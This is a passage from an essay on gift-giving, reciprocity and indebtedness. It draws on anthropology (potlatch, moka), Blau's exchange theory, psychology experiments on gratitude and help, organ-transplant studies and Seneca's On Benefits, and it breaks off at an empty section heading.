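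Some societies have turned the rivalry into an institution. The peoples of the Pacific Northwest, including the Tlingit, the Haida, the Tsimshian and the Kwakwaka'wakw (whom older books call the Kwakiutl), gave away large amounts of property at feasts called potlatches. They held these in their winter towns for weddings, initiations and funerals. According to Mauss, a chief could keep his rank only by showing that fortune favored him, and he could show this only by spending his wealth and so putting others "in the shadow of his name". People said that a mythical chief who never gave a potlatch had a "rotten face".

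Guests at a potlatch had to return gifts with interest, which Mauss puts at between 30 and 100 percent a year. The rule also applied between ranks, so a man whose chief had given him one blanket for some service would give back two when the chief's family celebrated a marriage. Those who failed to return a potlatch lost face, and among the Kwakwaka'wakw, Haida and Tsimshian they could be enslaved for debt. A chief who was sure of his position could refuse a gift, but he then had to hold an even richer feast himself.

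Sometimes the host destroyed his property instead of giving it away. Chiefs burned boxes of fish oil and thousands of blankets, and broke valuable engraved sheets of copper and threw the pieces into the sea to "flatten" a rival. Mauss explains that a host who destroys his goods cannot seem to want anything back. The rival still lost face unless he destroyed as much himself. Here he was lowered by failing to match a public display of wealth, not by a debt, since he had received nothing to repay.

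In Mauss's Latin terms, the giver is *magister*, the greater, and someone who accepts without giving back more becomes *minister*, the lesser or the servant. He also called the potlatch a "monstrous product" of the ordinary system of presents, so it would be a mistake to interpret all gift-giving by its example.

The moka of the Mount Hagen area, in the Highlands of Papua New Guinea, is a similar contest with less destruction. Its leaders, called big men, inherit no office and gain followers through oratory, persuasion and generosity. One group gives pigs, shells and, more recently, money to another, which must later return more than it received. The anthropologist Andrew Strathern, who studied these exchanges in *The Rope of Moka* (1971), explained that strictly speaking only the excess is moka. If one man gives ten pigs and gets back fifteen, ten of the fifteen repay his gift and the other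 five bring prestige to the man who returned them.

The television film *Ongka's Big Moka* (1974) follows a big man of the Kawelka people who had spent nearly five years preparing a single gift. He was trying to assemble 600 pigs, some cows and cassowaries, a motorcycle, a truck and about £5,500 in cash. Most of this was not his, so he had to persuade dozens of relatives and allies to raise animals and hand them over on the right day. At the end he tells the recipients that he has won, because he has knocked them down by giving so much.

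But the recipients had earlier given a moka to Ongka's side, and they could try to outdo him in a few years. The lead passes back and forth, so a group that is behind has not lost for good. This is close to Hobbes's noble contention, in which the hope of making a return keeps the rivalry friendly. The great potlatches were more dangerous to the loser because the host was trying to destroy that hope.

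### Why charity wounds

A person who receives charity usually has no hope of outdoing the giver with a return gift. Mauss thought that charity was "still wounding for him who has accepted it", and that modern morality was trying to do away with the "unconscious and injurious patronage of the rich almsgiver". In support, he mentioned a "curious essay" by the American writer Ralph Waldo Emerson.

In "Gifts" (1844), Emerson writes that "we do not quite forgive a giver" because we wish to support ourselves, and that we may turn on the person who feeds us. He is sorry to receive a gift when it invades his independence. When a gift delights him, he is ashamed that the donor can see he loves it more than the person who brought it. He sides with ungrateful receivers against their angry benefactors because he thinks it mean to expect gratitude.

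Emerson makes an exception for love. He says we can take anything from someone who loves us, because that is a way of receiving it from ourselves, but not from anyone who "assumes to bestow". This helps explain the case of the two sisters and the kidney, which Hobbes could not easily explain. It is less helpful about gifts from strangers. A hungry family at a food bank needs food from volunteers who don't love them. Emerson wanted to be self-sustaining, and he was writing for readers who had some chance of supporting themselves.

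The British anthropologist Mary Douglas gave a different explanation in her foreword to the 1990 translation of Mauss. She had worked for some years at a foundation that had to give away large sums each year to keep its tax exemption. New staff soon learned that "the recipient does not like the giver, however cheerful he be." Douglas blamed the foundation's wish to get nothing back. She argued that a donor who refuses any return places the gift outside "any mutual ties", so it does nothing for the relationship. She concluded that there should not be any free gifts.

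She thinks the receiver suffers because the giver does not want to be tied to him, whereas Hobbes thinks he suffers because the gift ties him to the giver forever. Both can be true of the same person. A man whose rent a charity has paid may feel that he can never be free of the debt, and also that nobody at the charity thinks he has anything they could want. These problems call for different remedies. Telling him that he owes nothing relieves him of the debt but makes the slight worse. Asking him to help at next month's dinner, if the charity really needs him, gives him a way to take part.

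Douglas goes too far when she rejects free gifts altogether. If someone pulls a stranger out of a river and leaves without giving a name, no lasting tie forms, but the stranger has still received a great benefit and has little reason to feel slighted. The stranger was in danger only for a moment, whereas a foundation deals year after year with people it has classified as needy. Blau reports a related point that the German sociologist Georg Simmel made about families. A useful present can humiliate a poor relative because its obvious usefulness shows that the giver sees him as needy rather than as an intimate. A winter coat may therefore hurt more than a bottle of wine that cost the same.

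### How one-sided services become power

In *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964), the American sociologist Peter Blau set out to explain how the receiver can lose the ability to say no, as well as rank or self-respect. He saw the potlatch and the modern workplace as products of the same social forces.

On his account, anyone who gives a valuable gift claims superiority over the receiver. Receivers deny this claim by returning as much, make their own claim by returning more, and confirm the giver's by returning less. Refusing the gift seldom helps because, as at a potlatch, it looks like an admission that the receiver cannot repay. A poor man therefore cannot meet the customary obligations both to accept gifts and to repay them.

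Blau defines power as the ability to impose one's will on others despite resistance, either by punishing them or by withholding rewards that they regularly receive. Stopping a regular reward is a kind of punishment because people get used to what they are given and judge gains and losses from there. If a firm pays a Christmas bonus for the first time, the staff regard it as a present. After ten years they have planned their budgets around it, and its cancellation feels like a fine. A generous giver can therefore acquire power over receivers without making a threat.

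Blau adapts a scheme by another sociologist, Richard Emerson, to list four ways in which people who need a service can avoid having to obey whoever supplies it. They can give something the supplier wants in return, find another supplier, force the supplier to provide the service, or do without it.

Suppose Anna grows wheat on a few acres, and every spring her neighbor Carl plows them for free with the only tractor in the village. After five years, she has sold her oxen. Carl now mentions that he would like her vote at the meeting on how to divide the irrigation water.

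Anna might give Carl something in return. If he is bad with figures and she does his accounts, he needs her about as much as she needs him, and he will hesitate to pressure her. This works only if he wants what she can offer, so he can keep his power over her by hiring a bookkeeper.

Anna might find another supplier, such as a contractor in the next valley who would plow her land for $600 a year. Blau holds that people depend more on a supplier the more his terms beat the best they could get elsewhere. Relying on Carl saves Anna $600 a year, so she will give in to demands that cost her less than that and hire the contractor if they cost her more. If the contractor lowered his price to $200, she would give in only to demands that cost her less than $200. The contractor limits Carl's power over Anna, but that power ends only if she can get the same service elsewhere on equally good terms. Carl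 could remove the limit by buying the contractor out.

Anna cannot compel Carl alone, but she and the other smallholders might be able to together. They could win control of the village council and require him to plow for everyone at a fixed price. Blau counts the state's legal power as coercive force, so he expects people in Carl's position to discourage coalitions, defend law and order, and oppose political control of exchange.

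Finally, she could do without plowing by putting the land down to grass and keeping sheep. She may first have to change her mind about what she needs. Blau thought that religious and revolutionary ideals give people strength partly by making material comforts seem less important, though believers then come to depend on the movement that supplies the ideals. Carl benefits if everybody keeps thinking that a real farmer grows wheat.

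If all four ways are closed, Anna must vote as Carl wishes or lose the plowing. She can still give it up, and Blau concedes that people sometimes do this when the demands are too severe. Each demand also reduces Carl's power, because plowing that comes with conditions is worth less to her. Blau makes this point about an employer who cuts the pay of dependent workers, which makes other jobs look better.

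Carl may be kind and never ask for anything, but he still dominates Anna if he could interfere in her affairs whenever he liked and she could do nothing about it. This harm differs from the one Hobbes describes, since Anna may be fond of Carl and feel no humiliation.

Blau's theory also shows that being unable to repay a benefit does not by itself put anyone in the giver's power. A rich woman who pays for a student's medical training has considerable power over him while she could still stop paying the fees. Once he qualifies, she has nothing left to withhold, although he is no more able to repay her than before. He may still choose to do as she asks out of gratitude. Ruth, likewise, cannot take back what she did for Yakov. A small service that somebody has to renew every spring can give the supplier more power than an enormous gift that is already complete.

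### Receivers who are not lowered

Critics have objected that Blau makes power too one-sided. He counts as power only what is left when one person's influence is subtracted from the other's, so two people who influence each other equally have no power over each other. Baldwin, in *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), replies that the subtraction often makes no sense. If A can get B to play the piano and B can get A to rake the yard, there is no common unit, comparable to money, for working out who has more power. Baldwin also takes up the political scientist Jack Nagel's suggestion that if A has to reward, threaten or monitor B to get his way, B's reluctance is already affecting what A does. Nagel later drew back from this, because B may not have wanted these effects.

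The objection shows that a receiver can have power over a giver. A foundation that has to spend its money by the end of the year needs recipients, so a charity with a good record can set terms. But Blau could accept this case, since the charity is returning something the foundation wants. He also doesn't need an exact subtraction, because we can see that Anna has more to fear from a quarrel than Carl does without measuring power in units.

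In *Gifts*, a survey of the anthropology of giving, Yan (2020) accepts that giving creates rank among Melanesian big men, but argues that it may not do so where a class hierarchy or a state has already settled who is superior. In China, juniors give their elders and superiors presents called *xiaojing*, an expression of filial piety, and expect no equivalent in return. The receiver stays superior because accepting the present counts as a favor. In Japan, too, a subordinate's gifts can never balance the favors he has received from his superiors.

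Blau had noticed such cases. In the kula a chief may owe a commoner a gift, but a commoner never owes one to a chief. He explained that people see tribute as a return for the chief's leadership, so the chief gave first. This seems right about many chiefs, but if every gift from below counts as a return for some earlier benefit from above, no observation could show that a receiver had gained the higher rank without giving first. It is safer to say that an unreturned gift decides rank only when rank is open to dispute. Hobbes's remark about "no new depression" concerns a receiver of low rank, but a gift does not lower a receiver of settled high rank either.

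Large gifts do not always bring the giver authority, either. In rural Henan, in central China, Thomason found parents making heavy sacrifices to pay bridewealth, the wealth a groom's family gives when he marries, while the traditional authority of old over young was being reversed. Older women complained about this but kept paying. Blau would probably ask who needed whom. Parents who badly want their son to marry cannot credibly threaten to withhold the money, so the incoming daughter-in-law may have the stronger position even though she is the receiver.

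Gifts can also lower people without leaving them in debt. Yan describes North Indian villages where the dominant caste gives lower castes presents called *dan*, which they must accept and are not expected to return. The presents are supposed to carry away the giver's illness, death and misfortune, so taking them is like swallowing poison. Having to take on someone else's bad luck degrades the receivers.

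The remaining objection is that some people accept gifts without feeling bound to return them. The great-souled man forgets what he has received. Many of the first Europeans in North America thought that a present created no obligation, so they accepted what Native Americans gave them, offered nothing back and felt no shame. Their hosts, who had meant to begin a series of exchanges, thought them unfriendly and untrustworthy.

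Blau would reply that such receivers escape less than they think. Those who do not reciprocate lose credit and trust, and others eventually leave them out of further exchanges. This matters a great deal in a village, but much less to a traveler who will be gone by spring. A receiver can also be dependent without feeling obligated. Anna could decide, perhaps rightly, that she owes Carl nothing, but she would still need someone to plow the field in March.

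## Do people resent help they cannot return?

Hobbes predicted that people who can never repay an equal will secretly hate him. Hidden hatred is hard to measure, so psychologists have mostly studied related reactions and behavior: whether people ask for help, whether they accept it, what they think of the helper, how they feel about themselves and what they give back. These do not always go together. For example, a woman may turn down a loan from a friend because she is fond of him and knows he is short of money.

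### Do people want a chance to repay?

In 1971 the American psychologists Greenberg and Shapiro gave people a task that was hard to complete without a partner's help. Those who didn't expect a chance to help the partner later were less willing to ask for help than those who did. Greenberg thought they were avoiding indebtedness. But a considerate person also hesitates to take up someone's time when she can't make up for it. So people find it harder to ask for a favor they can't return, but they may not resent the person who does it for them.

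*Obligation, Donor Resources, And Reactions To Aid In Three Cultures* (Gergen, Ellsworth and colleagues, 1975) reports an experiment on what receivers think of a giver. People in the United States, Sweden and Japan played a betting game, and when a player was losing badly, another player sent him some chips. The donor told him to keep them, to return the same number later, or to return them with interest. In all three countries, players preferred the donor who asked for the same number back. This fits Mary Douglas's view that a donor who wants nothing back slights the receiver. But these players were able to repay, and a few chips from a rival are more like a loan than like an upbringing or a kidney. Players could also like the lender better without resenting the giver.

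Refusing to help for fear of causing resentment may cause more of it than helping would. In *Material Aid And Social Attraction* (Morse and Gergen, 1971), participants represented six imaginary countries, some of them in great need, which either received aid from a seventh country or were denied it. Participants who were denied aid liked the seventh country much less than before, especially if their need was great. Those who received aid liked it only a little more, and great need did not make them like it any more, so giving aid probably won't win a donor much affection.

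### What the giver seems to expect

In 2006 the psychologist Philip Watkins and his colleagues separated gratitude from indebtedness by asking people how they would feel if they received a favor described in a story. The more clearly the giver expected something back, the more indebted and the less grateful people expected to feel. They also thought they would be less likely to help that giver in the future, so givers who make it clear they expect a return may receive less help. The participants only imagined the favor, though, and people can be wrong about how they would feel.

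Later work supports the finding about gratitude better than the one about indebtedness. The psychologist Jo-Ann Tsang, also in 2006, asked students in one study to recall a favor done for kind or selfish motives, and in another to read a story about such a favor. Kind motives increased gratitude but made no clear difference to indebtedness. *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness* (Chan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) repeated both studies with 759 American students. The helper's motive explained about 33 percent of the variation in gratitude for remembered favors and 16 percent for the favor in the story, but no more than about 1 percent of the variation in indebtedness in either study. Participants who thought the helper expected a return tended to be less grateful (a correlation of −0.28) and slightly more indebted (0.17). Chan and colleagues also describe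 2022 work by Welsh and colleagues in which selfish help instead produced *less* indebtedness than kind help.

It is also uncertain how well these feelings predict what people do. In a well-known experiment by Monica Bartlett and David DeSteno, a stranger secretly working for the researchers fixed a problem with the participant's computer. Participants she had helped later spent more time than others on a tedious survey for her, apparently out of gratitude. *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity*, a replication that added a measure of indebtedness, did not reproduce the result. People who had received help did not help more than others, and neither emotion was associated with how much they helped. Reviews of the wider research find that grateful people tend to be more helpful, so the failed replication casts more doubt on that experiment than on the general link between gratitude and helping.

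### Guilt, obligation and a formula for both

Studies of indebtedness may disagree because the word covers two feelings. Gao, Jolly and colleagues (2024), in *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness*, distinguish guilt at having burdened someone who cares from obligation towards someone who expects repayment. In their survey of 1,619 Chinese students, 92 percent attributed their indebtedness in daily life to guilt at burdening the helper, and 39 percent to pressure to repay a helper with ulterior motives. Gratitude, guilt and obligation all made students feel a greater need to repay, gratitude most of all. But students were less likely to refuse help if they expected to feel grateful, and more likely to refuse it if they expected to feel guilty or obliged.

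The researchers then had 108 students play a game in which each round threatened them with 20 seconds of electric shocks. The students were told that a stranger had spent part of 20 yuan (about $2.70) to shorten the shocks, but a computer had set the amounts. In some rounds they were told that the stranger knew repayment was possible, and in others that the stranger believed it was impossible. The students could always send back some of their own 25 yuan. They felt more obligation towards helpers who knew they could be repaid, and more guilt and gratitude towards helpers who thought they could not. Their overall indebtedness was nearly the same, though slightly higher towards helpers who expected no repayment. If guilt and obligation move in opposite directions like this, experiments that measure only overall indebtedness can easily reach different results.

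When students were free to refuse help, they refused it 37 percent of the time if the helper knew about repayment and 30 percent if not. They were also less likely to refuse when the helper had spent more. This doesn't fit the idea that the largest gifts are the hardest to accept, although in this game more spending by the helper also meant less pain for the student.

Gao and colleagues turned their account into a formula for how much a receiver will give back. In slightly simplified notation, the receiver chooses the return R that makes U as large as possible:

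U = θπ + (1 − θ)[φC + (1 − φ)O]

Here π is the value of the money the receiver keeps, and θ is how greedy she is. C is communal concern, which combines guilt and gratitude, and O is obligation. The weight φ is how much she cares about communal concern compared with obligation.

To work out C and O, the receiver asks how much the helper expects back and how much the helper cares. The expected return, E, is zero if the helper believed repayment was impossible. Otherwise the model sets E equal to D, the amount the helper spent. Perceived care, ω, is the share of the helper's 20 yuan that went on helping, minus a penalty for seeming to want it back:

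ω = (D − κE) / 20

The number κ measures how far a suspected wish for repayment spoils the impression of kindness. Communal concern calls for returning the share ω of the receiver's own 25 yuan, while obligation calls for returning exactly E. The receiver feels worse the further her return is from either amount:

C = −((25ω − R) / 25)²

O = −((E − R) / 25)²

Suppose a helper spends 10 yuan and κ is 0.4. If he believed that repayment was impossible, E is 0 and ω is 0.5, so a receiver moved only by communal concern would return 12.50 yuan and one moved only by obligation would return nothing. If he knew that repayment was possible, E is 10 and ω falls to 0.3, so the first would return 7.50 yuan and the second 10. A receiver with no greed returns a weighted average of the two amounts. If she cares mostly about communal concern (φ = 0.8), suspecting that the helper wanted repayment lowers what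 she returns from 10 yuan to 8. If she cares mostly about obligation (φ = 0.2), the same suspicion raises it from 2.50 yuan to 9.50.

The formula explained 79 percent of the variation in what students returned, and did better than a model in which people simply match what the helper did. A related formula predicted 80 percent of their decisions about whether to accept help, but always guessing "accept" would have been right about two-thirds of the time, and simpler versions of the formula did about as well as the full one. Brain activity, scanned in 53 students, predicted what they returned only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.19.

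Everyone in the experiment was able to repay, so it is only indirect evidence about benefits that people can never return. The participants were also all Chinese students, and Gao and colleagues suspect that guilt is more prominent in East Asia than in the West. They note that Japanese people often respond to help with "I am sorry" as well as "thank you".

### What help implies about the receiver

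Help from someone who wants nothing back can still hurt if it suggests that the receiver could not cope alone. In 1982 the psychologists Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna built the threat-to-self-esteem model around this idea. They argued that help is usually a mixture of support and threat. It brings a practical benefit and shows that somebody cares, but it may also make the receiver feel like a failure. Which effect is stronger depends on the giver, the receiver, the kind of help and the situation. A receiver whose self-esteem is mainly supported feels good, likes the giver and is content to go on receiving, while one whose self-esteem is mainly threatened feels bad, thinks less of the giver and tries to manage on her own.

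A chef who cannot change a tire will probably be glad when a stranger does it for him, but he may be less pleased if the stranger fixes his sauce. The model predicts this difference before anyone asks him how he feels, because his pride depends on cooking and not on changing tires. Without such predictions, the model would be circular, since researchers could call any help that people disliked "threatening".

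Fisher and Nadler compared help from similar and dissimilar people in *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient on Recipient's Reactions*. Help from a similar person lowered the recipient's self-esteem and self-confidence, while help from a dissimilar person raised them. This is probably because we compare ourselves with people like us, so their success makes our failure look like our own fault. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to Hobbes's point about equals.

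Fisher and Nadler also varied how much the donor had. People who received aid from a donor with few resources saw themselves more positively than people who got no aid, but did less to help themselves. Those who received aid from a donor with plenty saw themselves less positively and tended to do more to help themselves. The discomfort of receiving help may therefore be useful, because it can push people to become independent, though this is little help to people who have no way to do so.

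Extra information can remove the threat a benefit poses without changing the benefit. *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* (Nadler, 2002) describes experiments in which women who believed they had become leaders because of their sex chose less demanding tasks than women who believed they had earned the role on merit. But women who also heard good things about their qualifications did not choose easier tasks.

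### Help from a group of higher status

A person can also feel that help lowers their group. Nadler distinguishes autonomy-oriented help, which gives people the tools to solve a problem themselves, from dependency-oriented help, which gives them the full solution. A rich country gives the first kind when it trains a poorer country's engineers, and the second when it keeps sending its own. Nadler expects members of lower-status groups to accept full solutions if they think the groups' ranking is fair and stable. If they think it is unfair and could change, he expects them to resist such help or ask only for tools. He also expects higher-status groups to prefer giving full solutions because these preserve their lead, though he does not deny that they may also care about the people they help.

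Nadler and Halabi (2006), in *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations*, report four experiments on this question in Israel. In the first, they told 67 students that a test had placed them in a group of "specific perceivers", who were worse at a certain kind of thinking than "global perceivers". They told some students that these results stayed the same from test to test, and others that the results could change. Each student then did badly on a set of anagrams, and about half received a note in which a global perceiver gave four of the answers.

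Students who received this help felt worse if they believed the ranking could change than if they believed it was stable, scoring 3.20 against 4.58 on a seven-point scale of mood. Without help, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. When the students who had received help then divided money, 62.5 percent of those who thought the ranking could change favored their own group, compared with 23.5 percent of those who thought it was stable. Among the few who wrote back to the helper, all three who thought the ranking could change wrote something like "Thanks, but I can handle it myself," while those who thought it was stable were friendly.

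The researchers found a similar pattern among 71 Arab pupils at an Israeli high school. As the pupils worked on a practice exam, an experimenter who had introduced himself as either Jewish or Arab pointed to the answers to four hard questions. When the helper was Jewish, pupils felt worse if they had just read that the gap between Arab and Jewish exam scores was narrowing than if they had read that it was constant. When the helper was Arab, what they had read made little difference. In a further study of 64 pupils, help from a Jewish experimenter seemed to hurt mainly those who had first read about Arab contributions to civilization. The difference in the effect of help between these pupils and the others was statistically significant for how they divided money and rated Jews, but not for mood.

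In the last experiment, 56 high school students tried to solve arithmetic problems, three of which had no solution. On each of those three, they could ask a student at a more prestigious school for the answer, ask for a hint, or go without help. One group had read an article praising their own school and had heard that it was catching up with the more prestigious one. Nobody in this group asked for an answer. On average, they asked for a hint on about 1.7 of the three problems and went without help on 1.3. Students who had read the same article but heard that the gap between the schools was staying the same asked for 1.2 answers on average.

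That striking result comes from groups of only about 14 students each, and several other effects in the series are close to the threshold of statistical significance. Nadler and Halabi also acknowledge that news of a narrowing gap may have changed how students saw their group's status, not only how stable they thought it was. Some support comes from a US experiment they cite, in which Black participants had lower self-esteem after unsolicited help from a white person than after the same help from another Black person. None of these studies tested whether a chance to return the help would have made it easier to take.

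If Nadler is right, some people accept full solutions to their problems without resentment only because, like the duke's steward, they never expect to be the helper's equals.

### Support that the receiver does not notice

If people suffer because help makes them feel incapable, they should do better with help they don't notice. In 2000 the psychologist Niall Bolger and his colleagues tested this on couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar exam. Each day for about a month, both partners recorded in a diary whether they had given or received support. The examinees tended to be more depressed after they reported receiving emotional support. They did best when their partners reported giving support that they had not reported receiving. A partner might, for example, quietly deal with a bill or persuade the in-laws to visit another weekend.

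People also get more support when they are already having a bad day, which could make the support look harmful. Bolger's team took earlier moods into account, but a diary study cannot rule this out. Bolger and David Amarel therefore ran experiments, published in 2007, with women who were about to give a speech. Another student, working with the researchers, offered them support either openly or indirectly. Indirect support reduced the women's distress, while open support had no effect or made it worse. The women seem to have taken open support as a sign that they were not up to the task, as the threat-to-self-esteem model would predict.

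Unnoticed support partly meets Derrida's ideal of a gift that neither side recognizes, but nobody can refuse help they don't know about, or thank anyone for it. Hiding support can also deprive a couple of closeness. Later diary research by Marci Gleason and colleagues found that visible support often made people feel closer to their partners even as it worsened their mood. In an earlier study, Gleason's team found that people were in a better mood on days when they both gave and received support than on days when they only received it. This suggests that letting the receiver give some support too could be an alternative to hiding the help.

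### The tyranny of the gift

Organ transplants give people a benefit that is impossible to repay, which psychologists cannot provide in an experiment. Renée Fox, a sociologist, and Judith Swazey, a historian of science, studied American transplant medicine for decades and described what they called the "tyranny of the gift". They argued that because nothing a recipient can give is equal to an organ, donors, recipients and their families may find themselves in a "creditor-debtor vise". A brother who has given his sister a kidney may start to take an interest in what she eats and whom she marries, and she may feel that she has no right to object.

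Recent studies suggest that guilt is common. *Physical Exercise After Solid Organ Transplantation*, a 2024 review, cites research on 134 kidney recipients in which a large majority felt guilty, with an average score of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100. The review adds that some medical staff encourage patients to exercise as a way of honoring the donor. Patients who cannot manage it may then feel they have failed the donor as well as themselves.

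Even saying thank you can be painful. *Donor and Donation Images (DDI)*, a 2023 review, describes interviews with 27 heart recipients in Canada, where hospitals commonly encourage recipients to write to the donor's family. All 19 who wrote a letter found it highly distressing, and five others were too distressed to write one. Guilt about the donor's death is a common theme in this research, although recipients did nothing to cause it.

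Organ recipients' worries differ somewhat depending on whether the donor is dead or alive. In the interviews for *The psychosocial adjustment of kidney recipients across donation contexts* (2023), people with a kidney from a dead donor worried that the donor's family might expect them to show that they were indebted. One man, Giuseppe, said he was glad the donation was anonymous because the family "don't even know to whom they donated". People with a living donor worried more about the burden on the donor. A man in *Behind the Healing* (2025), whose wife had given him her kidney, said, "Sometimes I feel I should not have done it." Yet he also spoke thankfully of the support from his students and community, and others in the study described their new lives with delight.

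These recipients report a good deal of guilt and pressure but hardly any hatred of the donor. In Gao's terms, most of this is guilt towards someone who cared, while fear of a family's expectations is closer to obligation. The interview studies are small, though, and an average guilt score of 69 is hard to interpret without a comparison group, such as patients on dialysis.

Recipients may also be hiding resentment. *Raising aluminum foil fists* (2025), an article on anger in transplant medicine, argues that gratitude is close to compulsory for them. Clinics display the phrase "gift of life" on their walls, and one waiting room has a quilt of thank-you notes. Medical teams may expect patients on the waiting list to agree to resuscitation in an emergency, to prove their commitment to the life a transplant offers. Someone who is angry about side effects or how the staff treat her may find it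 hard to say so. Her anger may not be directed at the donor, but if it were, a survey could easily miss it.

### When is large help welcome?

Suppose a flood destroys a small town, and a rich city nearby pays to rebuild it. The town could never return the money, but that alone would probably not make its people resent the city. In the shock game, students refused help less often when it required a greater sacrifice from the helper, and kidney recipients can be very grateful for a gift they cannot match. The town would probably have liked the city much less if it had refused to help.

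The city's apparent motives would matter a great deal. If its mayor seemed to care about the town, people would tend to be grateful, though some might feel guilty about the expense. If he seemed to want votes or a favorable water treaty, they would be less grateful and more inclined to refuse the help. The evidence is strongest for gratitude, because researchers have repeated Tsang's experiments with a large sample. Motives have a small or inconsistent effect on how indebted people feel overall.

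The townspeople would also be more likely to resent the help if the two places had long been rivals and the town had been catching up. In that case they might welcome money and training for their own builders but dislike watching the city's crews do everything. Praising the town's builders might reduce the resentment if the praise was true, as might a real chance to help the city, such as by sheltering its people in the next flood. These predictions come from smaller experiments, mostly with students and minor favors.

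Culture probably changes the mixture of feelings more than it changes whether people want to give something back. Players in the United States, Sweden and Japan all preferred the donor who asked for an equal return. Guilt may be a larger part of indebtedness in East Asia than in the West, though no one has yet compared the two regions using Gao's method. If so, people in a flooded Japanese town might worry more about what the help had cost the city, while people in a flooded Swedish town might worry more about what the city would want in return.

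## Can someone who cannot repay remain the giver's equal?

Experiments can show whether people feel lowered by help they cannot return, but not whether they are right to feel this way. Seneca thought they were wrong, and in *On Benefits* he argues at length that a receiver who can never repay may still be the giver's equal. He wrote the book between 56 and 64 CE, and for most of that time he was an adviser to the emperor Nero, whose gifts had made him very rich.

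Seneca addressed *On Benefits* to Aebutius Liberalis, a generous friend who often said it was disgraceful to be outdone in giving benefits. Aristotle's great-souled man would have agreed, and Hobbes later argued that being outdone in this way by an equal leads to hatred. Seneca replies to Liberalis in Book V, and his reply depends on his account in Book I of what a benefit is.

### The benefit and the thing given

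In chapter 5 of Book I, Seneca says that a benefit is the giver's goodwill, which "exists only in the mind" in Aubrey Stewart's 1887 translation, *L. Annaeus Seneca On Benefits*. A gift of money or a consulship is only a sign of the benefit. Seneca imagines ransoming a friend from pirates, only for another pirate to catch the friend and imprison him. The second pirate has taken away the friend's enjoyment of the benefit, but he cannot undo the kindness.

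Seneca argues in chapter 7 that if benefits consisted of things, a larger gift would always be a greater benefit. But people are sometimes more grateful to a poor man who gladly gives something small than to a rich man who grumbles as he hands over a fortune. This shows that goodwill matters, not that it is all that matters. For example, a man dying of thirst has more reason to thank a friend who brings water than one who only wishes he had some.

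Seneca allows for this possibility in Book II, chapters 34 and 35, where he says that Latin uses one word, *beneficium*, for both the kind act and the money or house it provides. Goodwill repays the act, but the money or house still requires a material return. A receiver with no money can therefore repay part of what he owes at once. *Miriam T. Griffin, Seneca on Society* (Hasic, 2014), a review of a book by the ancient historian Miriam Griffin, reports her view that Seneca deliberately stretched the ordinary meaning of *beneficium* so that readers would think less about the gift and more about the person giving it.

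Seneca's favorite example of a poor giver is Aeschines, a pupil of Socrates. The other pupils brought Socrates large presents. Aeschines had nothing worth giving, so he gave himself, and remarked that the others had kept back more than they gave. Socrates promised to return him a better man than he had received. Seneca concludes that Aeschines outdid even the wealthy Alcibiades.

### Why a willing receiver is never defeated

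Chapters 2 to 6 of Book V contain the main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The measure of a person's gratitude is the will to make a return.
2. Fortune decides how much people can return, but it is in everyone's power to want to.
3. People lose a contest of benefits only if they give up wanting to make a return.
4. So nobody who goes on wanting to repay is defeated, however little they can give.
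5. There is no disgrace in failing to do what is beyond one's strength, as long as one tries.
6. So people who cannot repay have no reason to be ashamed, and they remain the giver's equals in will.

Seneca supports the third premise with examples from sport and war. He says the Spartans banned their young men from boxing and the pancratium, a brutal form of wrestling, because the loser in those contests has to admit defeat. They allowed footraces, where a slower runner loses without surrendering. Similarly, a soldier who dies with his weapons in his hands has been killed but not conquered. For Seneca, a receiver who cannot repay but would if he could is also unconquered.

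Seneca also argues that if Liberalis were right, nobody could accept anything from a king, since kings can give a great deal and can receive only inadequate returns. Nor could anyone accept the teaching of someone like Socrates, who wanted almost nothing that other people had. Liberalis would presumably not want to rule out either.

Seneca sometimes says that no one can be outdone in benefits, and sometimes that people often are, especially by their parents, but without disgrace. He probably means that people can be outdone in what they give but not in will. This reading makes the argument consistent, but the argument then proves only that the receiver can be the giver's equal in will. In chapter 4, the poor receiver tells his rich friend that they are equal in the way that lightly armed men are equal to a large force "armed to the teeth". The lightly armed men may be just as brave, but most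 of them would die in the battle.

The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because people cannot always feel goodwill when they owe it. In Book II, chapter 18, Seneca says that nothing makes a decent person more wretched than a duty to love someone he does not like. A perfectly wise man could manage it, but Seneca says he is writing for imperfect people who often struggle with their feelings. A man who has come to loathe his benefactor may sincerely wish he felt grateful and still not want anything good to happen to the benefactor.

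### Receiving gladly and still owing

If the will is what counts, receivers can begin to repay as soon as they accept. In Book II, chapter 22, Seneca calls glad acceptance the "first instalment" of repayment and advises receivers to show their pleasure openly, so that the giver can see he has pleased them as he wanted to. His model is Furnius, whose father had fought on Mark Antony's side in the civil war. When the emperor Augustus pardoned the father, Furnius complained that Augustus had done him one wrong, by making him live and die owing more gratitude than he could ever repay. This pleased Augustus so much that he readily granted Furnius's other requests.

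The Stoics went further and said that whoever receives a benefit with goodwill has already returned it. Seneca imagines an opponent who compares giving to a game of catch, in which a good player must throw the ball back as well as catch it. Seneca replies that if something outside the player's control stops him from throwing, the game is incomplete but the player is no worse. He adds that the sculptor Phidias has finished his work once he has made the statue, even if he never sells it. Likewise, a giver who wanted to help and please someone has succeeded once he has done so, and anything he gets afterwards is extra.

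Seneca says that someone who accepts a gift gladly still owes a material return and must look for chances to make one. Otherwise, a rich man could accept a poor man's savings with a warm smile and consider himself even. Seneca thinks glad acceptance lets people "owe it with a quieter conscience".

In Book VII, chapters 14 to 16, Seneca considers a receiver who has looked for such chances for years without success. His benefactor never needs a loan or nursing when the receiver could provide it. In another case, pirates do capture the benefactor. The receiver mortgages his property, sails through winter storms and searches the wilderness for the pirates, only to find that someone else has paid the ransom. Seneca answers that the benefactor should say the kindness has been returned, while the receiver should go on thinking that it has not.

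Seneca tells the giver to think he has been repaid and the receiver to think he still owes something. Taken literally, they cannot both be right. Seneca's aim is practical. He wants to leave ungrateful people no excuse, and he compares the rule with the strictness of earlier Romans, who held debtors to their word even if the money had been lost in a fire. But the rule also protects the two men's equality. If the giver thinks he has been repaid, he will not use the old kindness to get his way. The receiver will not drop his friend as soon as he has a good excuse, because he thinks he is still in his debt.

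### What the weaker party can give

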